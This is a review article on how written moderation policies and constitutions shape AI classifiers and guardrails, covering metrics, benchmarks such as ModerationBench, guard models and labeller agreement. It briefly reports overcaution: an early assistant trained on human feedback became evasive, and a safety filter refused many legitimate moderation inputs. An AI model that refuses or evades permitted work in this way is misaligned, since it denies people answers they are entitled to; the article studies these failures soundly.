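# Written principles and guardrails in content-moderation models: their effect on accuracy, over-blocking and compliance

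## How written rules enter a moderation model, and how its accuracy is measured

Content moderation means finding material that breaks a set of rules and acting on it, for instance by removing it or adding a warning. Social media platforms moderate what their users post, and AI chatbot companies moderate what people type and what the chatbot answers. Both handle far more content than people could read, so they rely on classifiers. A moderation classifier labels a piece of content as permitted or not, often with a category such as harassment and a score for how likely a violation is.

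Findings about a platform's classifier may not apply to a chatbot's guardrail (a check that blocks, flags or reroutes content), and vice versa. The classifier works on posts that people wrote for one another, and its mistakes can remove someone's post. The guardrail also has to handle jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make an AI model give answers its safeguards should prevent, and its mistakes can deny a user an answer.

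Moderation policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's. A traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it. It learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and imitates those labels. Developers now increasingly give models the policy text in some form, but it is hard to establish whether this improves their verdicts.

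### Constitutional AI

Much of the vocabulary comes from a method for training chatbots. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using human labels for harm. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically needed tens of thousands of human judgements about which of two answers was better. In Anthropic's earlier work, it had also made the assistant evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies.

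Training ran in two stages. The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They asked it to criticise each answer against a principle and then rewrite it. They repeated this for four rounds, each time drawing a principle at random from the 16 they had written, many of them close variants. They then continued training (fine-tuned) a second model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

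In the next stage, AI feedback replaced human feedback. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose between them in a multiple-choice format, again using a randomly drawn principle. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used these choices, plus 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness only, to train a preference model that scores answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to score well. Crowdworkers rated the result as more harmless than assistants trained on human feedback. Too much of this training produced harsh replies and stock reassurances, so Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage them.

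The method changes how an assistant responds, so it isn't moderation in the sense above. It doesn't produce a filter or judge users' posts, and the finished assistant doesn't look up the principles when it answers. In the paper's closest test to classification, models had to pick the more helpful, honest and harmless answer from each of 438 pairs. Larger models did better, and when they wrote out their reasoning before choosing, they did nearly as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This was early evidence that a language model could do some of the judging in place of people.

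### Four places where the rules can enter

The most direct way to give a model written rules is through its prompt. An operator pastes the moderation policy into the instructions of a general-purpose language model, adds the content, and asks for a verdict. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Spotify, compares this with the older pipeline, in which human annotators follow guidelines and their labels are used to train a model. When the guidelines change, the existing labels become outdated, and relabelling is often impractical. With the policy in the prompt, an editor changes a sentence and the new rule applies at once.

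Putting the rules in a prompt is convenient, but a large training set averages out some of its own errors and a prompt does not. Palla and colleagues point to work in which using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing the capitalisation, altered a model's output. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) also warns of prompt injection, where the content under review contains instructions to the model, and concludes that the approach is not stable enough without further checks.

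Rules can also enter through the guide that labellers follow, so that the classifier learns them indirectly, from the labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier this way. Annotators followed written instructions, which staff rewrote after regular sessions on ambiguous cases and on cases where annotators and internal auditors disagreed. The team found that vague instructions made annotators rely on their own judgement, which led to inconsistent training data.

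A newer variant replaces the annotator with a large language model. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a separate document for each category of harm at the technology company Cisco. The harassment document has more than 300 lines of required elements, decision logic, exceptions and worked examples. The model reads the whole document for every conversation and produces a label, which other systems then use for training or testing.

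Written rules can enter even earlier, by determining which training examples are created. Markov and colleagues used this method to fill gaps in the training data for OpenAI's 2023 classifier. Real examples of self-harm content were scarce, so they had a language model write some from templates. They also added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to stop the classifier from treating the mere mention of a group as hateful, which raised its area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. Large amounts of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

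In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on examples that a language model writes for each kind of permitted and restricted content listed in a written constitution. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea in much finer detail, with 2,416 subcategories under its harmful headings, including harmless near-misses, and 524 more for plainly safe content. Because such a constitution determines what data is created, whereas an ordinary taxonomy sorts existing data, a gap in the text can become a gap in the training data. Changing a rule requires generating new data and retraining the classifier.

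Finally, a developer can train a model to apply whatever policy it receives. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an example of such a policy-conditioned classifier. Its approach comes from an internal tool, for which OpenAI rewarded a model when its judgements under a policy matched those of human experts. An operator supplies a policy and gets a verdict, just as with prompting, but the model has already been trained for this task. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, and it uses small, fast classifiers of the older type to select content for the slower model to review.

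### One word, several documents

"Constitution" therefore means a list of principles for self-criticism in one paper, a specification for generating data in another and a labelling manual in a third. Even Anthropic has changed what it means by the word. The 2023 list in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and training still used one principle at a time. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document explaining the character and priorities it wants its model Claude to have. Claude uses this document to generate training conversations and rank possible answers. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) gives the length of the 2026 version as 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

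The word "constitution" is also misleading because of its legal overtones. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, objects that Claude's constitution is a tool for shaping a model's behaviour, and neither binds Anthropic nor creates legal liability.

How long and specific a "constitution" should be depends on whether it is used for training or for labelling. In 2023 Anthropic found that much longer and more specific principles tended to make its training less effective. For labelling, Berlin and Swanda argue for definitions hundreds of lines long. Training principles have to carry over to conversations nobody foresaw, whereas a labelling manual has to be detailed enough to settle borderline cases.

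### Counting the errors

To score a classifier, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the answers they count as correct. Every item then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a violation that the classifier flags, and a false positive (FP) is permitted content that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a violation that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is permitted content that it leaves alone. The usual measures follow from these counts:

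- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really break the rules.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of violations that the classifier flags.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of permitted content that it flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all verdicts that are correct.

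Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an item is flagged. Raising the threshold generally increases precision but reduces recall. Two equally good classifiers can therefore have quite different precision and recall if their operators choose different thresholds.

If 2,000 of 100,000 posts break the rules, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 1,800 violations. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 permitted posts, so nearly three in four of its flags are wrong. The table compares it with a classifier whose false-positive rate is 1% and with one that never flags anything.

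| | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Wrong flags | 4,900 | 980 | 0 |
| Missed violations | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 26.9% | 64.7% | undefined |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 98.8% | 98.0% |

The useless classifier has higher accuracy than the first one. Poor classifiers can score high accuracy on real data too. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) ran a crude keyword filter on about 1.7 million news comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, but its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with 94.1% for flagging nothing.

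Violations are often rarer than in either example. Among prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled from OpenAI's users, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At 0.04%, even the better classifier in the table would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 36 correct flags per 100,000 prompts, so a small change in the false-positive rate can determine whether such a filter is usable.

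The mix of content in the test matters just as much. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, the weaker classifier in the table would have a precision of 94.7% and an F1 of 0.92, without any change in its behaviour. Majumdar and colleagues found a similar gap with Gemini 3.5, which reached an F1 of 0.92 on posts Bluesky had already labelled as harmful and 0.60 on posts drawn at random. Scores from balanced benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how many wrong flags a platform would see in ordinary traffic.

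Classifiers that make very different errors can have the same F1. One with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 0.64, as does one with 50% precision and 90% recall, although the first misses half the violations and half of the second's flags are wrong. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails around AI models that reason in writing, nevertheless treats F1 as a reliable indicator of correct judgement. Wei and colleagues rightly warn that a summary score alone does not show whether a platform removes too much or too little. Precision and recall differed widely for Bluesky's own moderation system, which Majumdar and colleagues measured at 100% precision and 12% recall on 1,000 random posts. Only 2.7% of those posts, about 27, were unsafe, so one unsafe post moves recall by nearly four percentage points.

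Recall also takes more labelling to measure than precision. To measure precision, people check a sample of what the classifier flagged, but to measure recall they must find what it missed among everything it let through. Wei and colleagues calculate that if one unflagged item in 1,000 is a violation, estimating that rate to within 20% takes roughly 96,000 labels under simple random sampling. In their simulation, using a second classifier to sort the content into bands before sampling cut the labelling by up to half.

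### When the rules move the target

All these measures depend on the reference labels, and written rules can change the labels as well as the classifier. If the platform in the worked example rewrites its policy so that 2,000 of the 4,900 wrongly flagged posts count as violations, the unchanged classifier now has 3,800 correct flags and 2,900 wrong ones. Its precision rises from 26.9% to 56.7% and its F1 from 0.41 to 0.71. Someone who saw only these scores would conclude that detection had improved.

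Teams that write a more detailed policy tend to give it to the classifier and also have people or other models use it to label the test set. If the score then rises, the classifier may be finding more of the content the platform cares about, or the new labels may be closer to what the classifier already predicted. Telling these apart requires keeping the labels fixed or scoring the classifier a second time under the old rules.

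OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard illustrate how much a model's score depends on the reference labels. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for the larger model on a moderation dataset from 2022. The dataset's labels follow that year's categories, but OpenAI gave the model its internal policies, one of which it had adapted to account for later changes. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, the model had an F1 of 79.3% with a short handwritten prompt. Its accuracy was 46.3% on an internal test, where an item counted as correct only if the model matched the reference labels under several policies at once. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so a reader cannot rank the tests by difficulty from these numbers alone.

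Public benchmarks often lack written definitions of the content that models should flag. Berlin and Swanda point out that HarmBench, a common test set of harmful requests, has seven category names but no criteria for where each category ends. They also report that small differences in definition can change the share of content flagged tenfold. A guardrail's score on such labels measures its agreement with boundaries that nobody can inspect. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) compares guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify content as safe or unsafe. It first had to map nine safety datasets onto one list of 15 categories and relabel them, 32,460 items in total. Several language models checked the labels and people adjudicated. This makes the scores comparable, but it also means that models similar to those being tested helped determine the correct labels.

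Careful human labelling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For the Bluesky posts, two of the researchers labelled every item using the platform's published categories, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Still, Majumdar and colleagues judged only 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful to be unsafe. The scores don't show whether Bluesky over-flags or whether its moderators, whose detailed rules are not public, read the policy more strictly than the researchers did.

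The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, but Wei and colleagues found that it does not specify the metric, the reference labels or the test content. A platform could therefore meet the Act's wording by choosing the combination that makes its moderation look most accurate.

### What different studies can establish

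Experiments come closest to isolating how a policy's text affects a classifier's decisions when they give one model more or less of the policy and score every version against the same labels. Any errors in the labels still affect the results, and findings for one platform's rules may not apply to another's. Labelling studies instead measure whether people or models reach the same answer when they read the same document. Agreement makes the reference labels more reliable, but several models can agree on a bad reading, and a rule that is applied consistently can still be a poor rule.

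Researchers test whether a model follows the written rules or falls back on habits from its training by keeping the content fixed and changing the rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) calculates the share of items whose verdict changes between one policy and another, which counts wrong changes along with right ones. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) has a stricter image benchmark, which uses pairs in which the same picture is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another, and credits a model for handling the change correctly. Only the stricter kind of score measures steerability in the useful sense, meaning how far decisions change correctly when the policy does. Neither score measures how often such cases occur in real traffic.

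Laboratory attacks on classifiers trained from a constitution measure how hard the filter is to bypass and how many harmless requests it refuses. Developers usually change the training data, model and threshold along with the rules, so the effect of the written text is difficult to isolate. Records from deployed systems reflect the real mix of content, which laboratory tests lack, but they seldom include a parallel version without the new rules, and most violations the system missed go uncounted.

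Average scores can also hide differences in error rates between groups. A classifier with a low overall false-positive rate may wrongly flag posts in one dialect or from one group far more often than others, and detecting this requires an audit that breaks errors down by speaker or subject. Legal compliance requires separate evidence because a platform's rules and the law can differ. A model that applies the platform's policy perfectly may still take down lawful speech or leave unlawful content up.

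## Experiments that give the same model more or less of the policy

Majumdar and colleagues gave models more or less of Bluesky's policy and scored them on ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 posts from the platform. Detailed rules helped every model they tried. Similar experiments on hate-speech datasets have given mixed results.

### 4,000 posts and four prompts

ModerationBench has four subsets of 1,000 posts each. The first is a random sample of everything posted between March and December 2025, which shows how a classifier would do on ordinary traffic. The second contains posts that Bluesky had already labelled, spread evenly over nine categories such as porn, self-harm, threats and rudeness. The third contains the closest unlabelled match to each post in the second, drawn from 40 million other posts. The fourth comes from verified accounts of news organisations, universities, governments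 and similar bodies, where violations should be rare.

Before labelling the posts, the researchers ran a pilot with 100 of them, compared their answers and wrote rules for borderline cases such as artistic nudity and figurative threats. They looked at each post's text and images together but not at the conversation around it. They found no violations among the organisations' posts. They judged 34.6% of the look-alikes unsafe, so Bluesky had missed many violations that closely resembled posts it had caught.

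Each model then received one of four prompts. The shortest, at 242 words, gave only each label's name and a one-sentence definition. Another added Bluesky's community guidelines, 1,574 words that explain the reasons for the rules and list protected kinds of speech. A third instead added 1,198 words of detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes. The fourth included both additions. The short definition of "rude", for example, covers crude language and disrespectful comments that serve no constructive purpose. The detailed version adds that crude language is fine when it expresses exasperation or excitement and doesn't attack anyone.

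The researchers tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. All twelve can process images as well as text.

### Detailed rules led to fewer flags

On random posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The guidelines helped less, and mainly with Qwen models. When the prompt already had the detailed rules, adding the guidelines made some models flag slightly more posts.

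The improvement came mostly from fewer false positives. Models given only the label definitions flagged far more posts than the researchers did. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, F1 was high with every prompt, and the extra text made little difference. Models seem to recognise clear violations from a category name, but to need the details to avoid flagging harmless posts.

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the two best open-weight models, gave about 95% of the random posts the same safe-or-unsafe verdict whichever prompt they used. But when only two or three posts in a hundred break the rules, changing a few verdicts per hundred can halve the number of flags.

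Bluesky doesn't publish the rules that its human moderators follow, which makes this result harder to interpret, because Majumdar and colleagues had to reconstruct the detailed rules. They started with documentation from Hive, the company whose image classifier supplies the scores behind Bluesky's automated labels, and had the AI model Claude Sonnet turn it into policy points. For rudeness, intolerance and threats, which people label, they wrote notes that drew on Bluesky's transparency report.

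These notes exempt untargeted strong language, figurative violence and political criticism, much as the researchers did when they labelled the posts. A prompt with these exceptions would bring a model closer to the researchers' labels even if Bluesky's own moderators would judge the posts differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that detailed rules help a model reproduce the judgements of people who apply similar rules, but weaker evidence that they help it enforce Bluesky's actual policy.

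### What the scores mean for users

The table shows the results on random posts for models with the full policy. The counts are calculated from the published rates and assume 24 unsafe posts (2.4% of the sample), because the recall figures fit that number but not the 27 implied by the paper's main figure of 2.7%. The 2.4% share also appears in the paper's appendix.

| | Violations caught, of 24 | Wrong flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
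|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 16 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 15 | 19 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 14 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Bluesky's system flagged nothing wrongly in this sample, but it left seven out of eight violations unlabelled, so it did little to help readers. Gemini 3.5 caught five times as many violations, but nearly half of its flags were on permitted posts. Wrong flags are less harmful to an author when they add a warning than when they delete a post, and several of Bluesky's labels are warnings about material that the platform allows, such as consensual adult content.

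Gemini wrongly flagged 13 of the permitted posts, or about 1.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag around 15 million of the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected over the ten months, more than the 11.9 million labels that Bluesky applied in the same period. An estimate based on 13 wrong flags is rough, but it suggests that a model of this quality is better suited to choosing posts for human review than to acting alone.

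Recall is uncertain because the sample contains so few violations. A 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 47% to 82%, and for Bluesky's from about 4% to 31%. These ranges don't overlap, so Gemini's advantage over Bluesky is unlikely to be luck. The models' recall scores differ by at most two posts, which is too few to rank the models. The gap in wrong flags between Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 is more reliable.

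The look-alike posts contain a larger sample of violations. Models with the full policy found 84% to 88% of these violations, with F1 between 0.77 and 0.83. Bluesky scores zero on these posts only because the researchers chose posts that it had not labelled.

### Guard models did worse than general-purpose models

Majumdar and colleagues also tested two guard models on the same posts, comparing each with a general-purpose model from the same family. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was trained on a fixed list of harms that apply to chatbot conversations. Mistral's Shieldstral is a policy-conditioned classifier, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The counts are again calculated from the published rates.

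| | Policy in the prompt | Violations caught, of 24 | Wrong flags | F1 | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 10 | 104 | 0.14 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 12 | 62 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 20 | 46 | 0.44 | 2% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 23 | 315 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 21 | 75 | 0.35 | 2% |

Adding Bluesky's policy to the prompt improved Llama Guard, mainly by reducing its wrong flags, but the model remained far behind Llama 4 Scout, which the researchers treat as its base model. Llama Guard often missed targeted insults and non-explicit nudity, even though the policy defined both as violations. Its training on one set of categories evidently limits how far it can adapt to another.

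Shieldstral missed only one violation but flagged 34% of all random posts, probably in part because of how the researchers used it. They asked it ten yes-or-no questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as flagged if any answer scored above the default threshold of 0.5. If each question had a false-positive rate of 4%, and the errors were independent, the ten together would flag a third of permitted posts. A higher threshold might have given a much better balance between missed violations and false positives.

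Shieldstral also has only 3 billion parameters, while the Mistral model has 24 billion, so the gap between their results may be due as much to size as to safety training. These results also don't show how well either guard model does its intended job of checking what people ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers.

### Models read the same policy differently

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually chose the same label when both had the full policy. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 means perfect agreement, and it was higher on the other subsets. Many disagreements were about which kind of sexual content a post contained, and others were about whether the post broke the rules.

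The researchers asked each model to quote the rules behind its verdicts. In total, each quoted about half of the policy's 177 rules. The models tended to quote the same rules when they agreed on a label and different ones when they disagreed. For example, one post said that punching Nazis should be as American as apple pie. Gemma 4 called it a threat and quoted the ban on inciting violence, while Qwen3.5 called it safe and quoted the allowance for provocative political commentary. The models gave these quotations after their verdicts, so the quoted rules may be justifications found afterwards rather than the causes of the verdicts.

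Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, and their judgments matched only a little more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.27). Where one model's label was "rude" and the other's was "safe", the two researchers agreed in 40% of cases. A policy can contain both a prohibition and an exception that fit the same post, and adding rules doesn't help unless one of them settles which takes priority. Berlin and Swanda wrote their long definitions at Cisco to try to settle such conflicts in advance.

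### Other studies only partly agree

Two other experiments also found that more policy text helped on average. Palla and colleagues used 2,115 requests that people had typed into a music platform's playlist generator, so their results concern filtering prompts to an AI feature. They expanded each category's description in steps, from one line to full guidelines, and gave every version to GPT-4o mini. Average accuracy rose with more detail, though unevenly across categories.

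Rewriting the same rules in different styles also changed the results. A version with sections and bullet points did best and a wordy one did worst, so the benefit of added text comes from its content, not its length. Two other versions had almost identical average accuracy (78.9% and 79.0%) but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. A platform that only reformats its policy could therefore change which requests it blocks with almost no change in its overall accuracy.

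*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a system that researches a subject on the web and drafts a moderation policy from what it finds. Average F1 rose from 0.752 to 0.792 with one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 with another when the models used these drafts instead of the short definitions the system started from. Most of the gain was in violence, harassment and self-harm, where a short definition leaves many cases undecided, while scores for sexual content barely changed.

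A model cannot infer some rules from a category's name. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether drugs are necessarily a bad thing. A model without further guidance classified the question as harmless. The policy behind the reference labels counted rhetorical questions that play down the harm of drugs as a risk, which the model had no way to know without being told. *CoPE* (2025), which describes another policy-conditioned classifier, argues that a model can apply a vague ban on "offensive content" by relying on general ideas of what is offensive, but must read the text to apply a list of specific acts and groups.

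*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) provides the main contrary evidence. The study tested seven models on four English hate-speech datasets, with and without each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Six were structured decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and don't write text, and the seventh was CoPE. Adding the definition significantly improved agreement with the labels in 8 of the 28 comparisons and reduced it in 8, while the other 12 were inconclusive. Even CoPE did worse with the definition on three of the four datasets.

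The definitions had a strong effect on individual verdicts, changing up to 28% of them. In one case, a small Qwen model changed its verdict on 21% of the texts, correcting 7% and getting wrong another 14% that it had previously got right. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, express the net effect of added rules as a formula:

Change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct verdicts broken) / number of items

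For the Qwen model, that is a loss of seven percentage points. Badhe and Tiwari argue that people who add rules tend to look only at a model's mistakes. A rule that fixes one mistake may also apply to similar content that the model already handled correctly. An unordered list of rules also doesn't specify what to do when an exception and a prohibition both apply.

LEDGER keeps the official policy in the prompt and learns additional rules from 240 to 480 labelled examples. Within each section of the policy, the model checks exceptions before prohibitions, and every rule states when it doesn't apply. Because the model names the rule it used for each verdict, LEDGER can count the errors each rule corrects and causes, revise harmful rules and delete unused ones. On two datasets of hateful or biased posts and one of unfair contract terms, LEDGER raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for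 each label) by 4.2 to 11.1 percentage points compared with using the official policy alone.

LEDGER's rules come from the dataset's own labels, so they contain information about how its annotators decided, which a published definition may lack. How closely the labels match the written policy probably also explains much of the difference between ModerationBench and the hate-speech results. Majumdar and colleagues labelled their posts by applying the platform's definitions closely, and the prompts spelled out similar exceptions. The labels in a public hate-speech dataset may not follow its stated definition, so a model that applied the definition faithfully could lose points. For one of the four datasets, Paschalides and colleagues had to borrow a definition from an earlier paper.

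Their experiment tested a definition with short label descriptions, not a long policy full of exceptions, and most of the models were small. They also ran two commercial language models, but only with the definition, so the study doesn't show whether more capable models benefit from one.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about detail. Depending on the model and the dataset, longer definitions sometimes reduced missed violations and sometimes reduced false positives. They helped most with implicit hate. The paper shares three datasets with the study by Paschalides and colleagues, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

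### Written rules or past decisions

A platform can also guide a model with examples of earlier decisions. In ModerationBench, the alternative prompts contained the label definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had given each label and ten safe posts. Typical examples, meaning the posts closest to the average for their label, worked best. With these, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, against 0.60 with the full written policy, a difference equivalent to one extra wrong flag.

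Using examples cost far more than using the written policy, because the model processes all of them for every post. Running the whole benchmark with Gemini 3.5 cost $113 with typical examples and $41 with the full policy. With GPT-5.6, it cost $2,001 with the examples and $63 with the policy. Gemma 4 ran about 6.5 times slower with the examples. Examples of explicit content also triggered the safety filter around Gemini, which refused 11.4% of the posts that Bluesky had already labelled, compared with at most 0.7% when given written rules.

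Choosing the examples most similar to the post under review led to more false positives than choosing typical ones. The average false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7% with similar examples and 13.6% with typical ones, and many of the extra flags were for rudeness. In contrast, Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found that similar examples helped on a version of the same benchmark with images turned into text descriptions. When they gave a structured decision model called Jev the five most similar posts with their labels, its F1 rose from 73% to 79%.

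The two studies chose their examples differently. Majumdar and colleagues always included ten violations of every label, even when the post under review was innocent, and took their safe examples from organisations' accounts, which read unlike ordinary posts. Mazzoni and Failla used the five nearest posts, whether safe or not. Their examples also had the researchers' labels, which served as the reference labels. The examples in the original study had Bluesky's labels, and the researchers disagreed with about one in six of those. Examples may therefore help more than the near-tie in ModerationBench suggests.

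Mazzoni and Failla also tested rules and examples together on tasks where the model had to name the exact rule a post had broken. Adding five past decisions to the full list of rules raised Jev's accuracy by 12 percentage points in six large Reddit communities, by 5 on a broader Reddit test and by 22 on Facebook's hate-speech policy. The accuracy of Laya, an open-source model of the same type, rose little or fell on the Reddit tests, and rose only from 6% to 16% on Facebook's policy.

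In the reverse experiment, Jev already had the past decisions and could choose only among the rules that appeared in them. Adding the text of those rules lowered its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The comparison used inputs shortened so that both models could handle them, and the full text might have had a larger effect.

### A system that votes instead of reading the policy

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of precedent further with CaseLaw, a system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that makes decisions without reading a policy. A model first condenses a post into its most suspicious passages, main claim, topic and style. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 that moderators have labelled. It discards any that are not similar enough to the post and applies the most common label among the rest. If none remain, the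 post goes to a person. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases and the models stay the same.

Lu and colleagues make two main complaints about policy prompts. A language model can give different verdicts on the same borderline post when given the same prompt twice, and its verdicts depend on the prompt's wording and length and on where a rule appears in it. Experiments by Palla and colleagues support the complaint about wording. The evidence on repeatability is weaker, because Lu and colleagues measured how much results varied when different models prepared the summaries, not how much a policy prompt's verdicts varied. Repeatability also would not show that the verdicts were correct.

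Researchers tested CaseLaw on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Averaged over the levels, its precision and recall were both about 84%. A fine-tuned model scored about 77%, and a model that had only the policy in its prompt scored about 50%. The researchers then introduced four exemptions, including one for factual statements about a single individual. Together, the exemptions changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. CaseLaw fell to about 83%, the fine-tuned model to 65% and the model with only the policy in its prompt to 46%.

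CaseLaw had much more information than the methods it was compared with. It had 40,000 expert labels and received corrected ones after the policy changed. The policy prompt had no labelled examples, and a competing method that did use examples had to keep the outdated labels. The test therefore measures the value of a large, current set of labels at least as much as the value of voting. CaseLaw's macro-F1 was 84% with the full library and 64% with 1,000 cases.

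The library also has to be balanced. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, macro-F1 fell to 69%, and the system found only about half the posts in its worst category. Violations are much rarer than that on most platforms, so moderators would have to seek out unusual cases. A policy change like the one in the test would affect about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases, if they changed at the same rate as the whole benchmark. Moderators would need a written policy to find and relabel them.

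## Studies of whether detailed rules make labellers agree

If two people apply the same policy to the same post and disagree, what a classifier learns and how well it scores depend partly on who did the labelling. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared rudeness labels from Bluesky's moderation service and two of the researchers. Each pair agreed on 83% to 92% of posts, and language models matched Bluesky's labels on 84% to 91%. With labels this inconsistent, the test can't show whether a model is better or worse than a human moderator.

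Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the correct labels, but labellers can agree on a wrong label. A detailed rulebook can raise agreement without improving accuracy, for instance by requiring labellers to mark hard cases as allowed.

### Detailed guidelines usually help people agree

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 people into three groups and asked them all to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinions, another applied a short definition of hate speech, and the third followed detailed guidelines. Agreement within each group, measured by Fleiss' kappa (the equivalent of Cohen's kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.15 for the short definition and 0.78 for the detailed guidelines.

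The labellers with the short definition tended to disagree about the same posts as those giving opinions, so they were probably relying on their own views. Any two labellers with the short definition still gave the same answer 72.5% of the time, which shows how high an agreement figure can be when it isn't corrected for chance.

Guidelines don't always work this well. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, used professional labellers for seven tasks, mostly outside moderation. Ten labellers first tried about 50 items per task. The researchers answered their questions and rewrote the guidelines, and five people then labelled each of 1,500 items. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.39 for a medical privacy task with two possible answers to 0.84 for sorting billing scenarios into 31 categories. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so comparisons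 between tasks are rough. Still, some questions evidently leave room for judgement even after the guidelines have been carefully revised.

### How Cisco writes and revises its definitions

Berlin and Swanda's study at Cisco tested whether language models can apply definitions that are too long for people to keep in mind. It used conversations with chatbots, so its results are more relevant to guardrails than to moderating people's posts.

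Cisco's harassment constitution classes a conversation as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. It lists what does and doesn't count as each element. It also sets a level of caution for harassment, under which a model should flag a conversation only when all three elements are unambiguously present.

Every category has two labels, which models assign after reading the whole conversation. The intent label records whether someone tried to cause harm or obtain harmful material, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared. A user who asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the chatbot refuses. Another user who asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive harassing content without wanting it. With separate labels, a company can block the content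 without treating the second user as a harasser.

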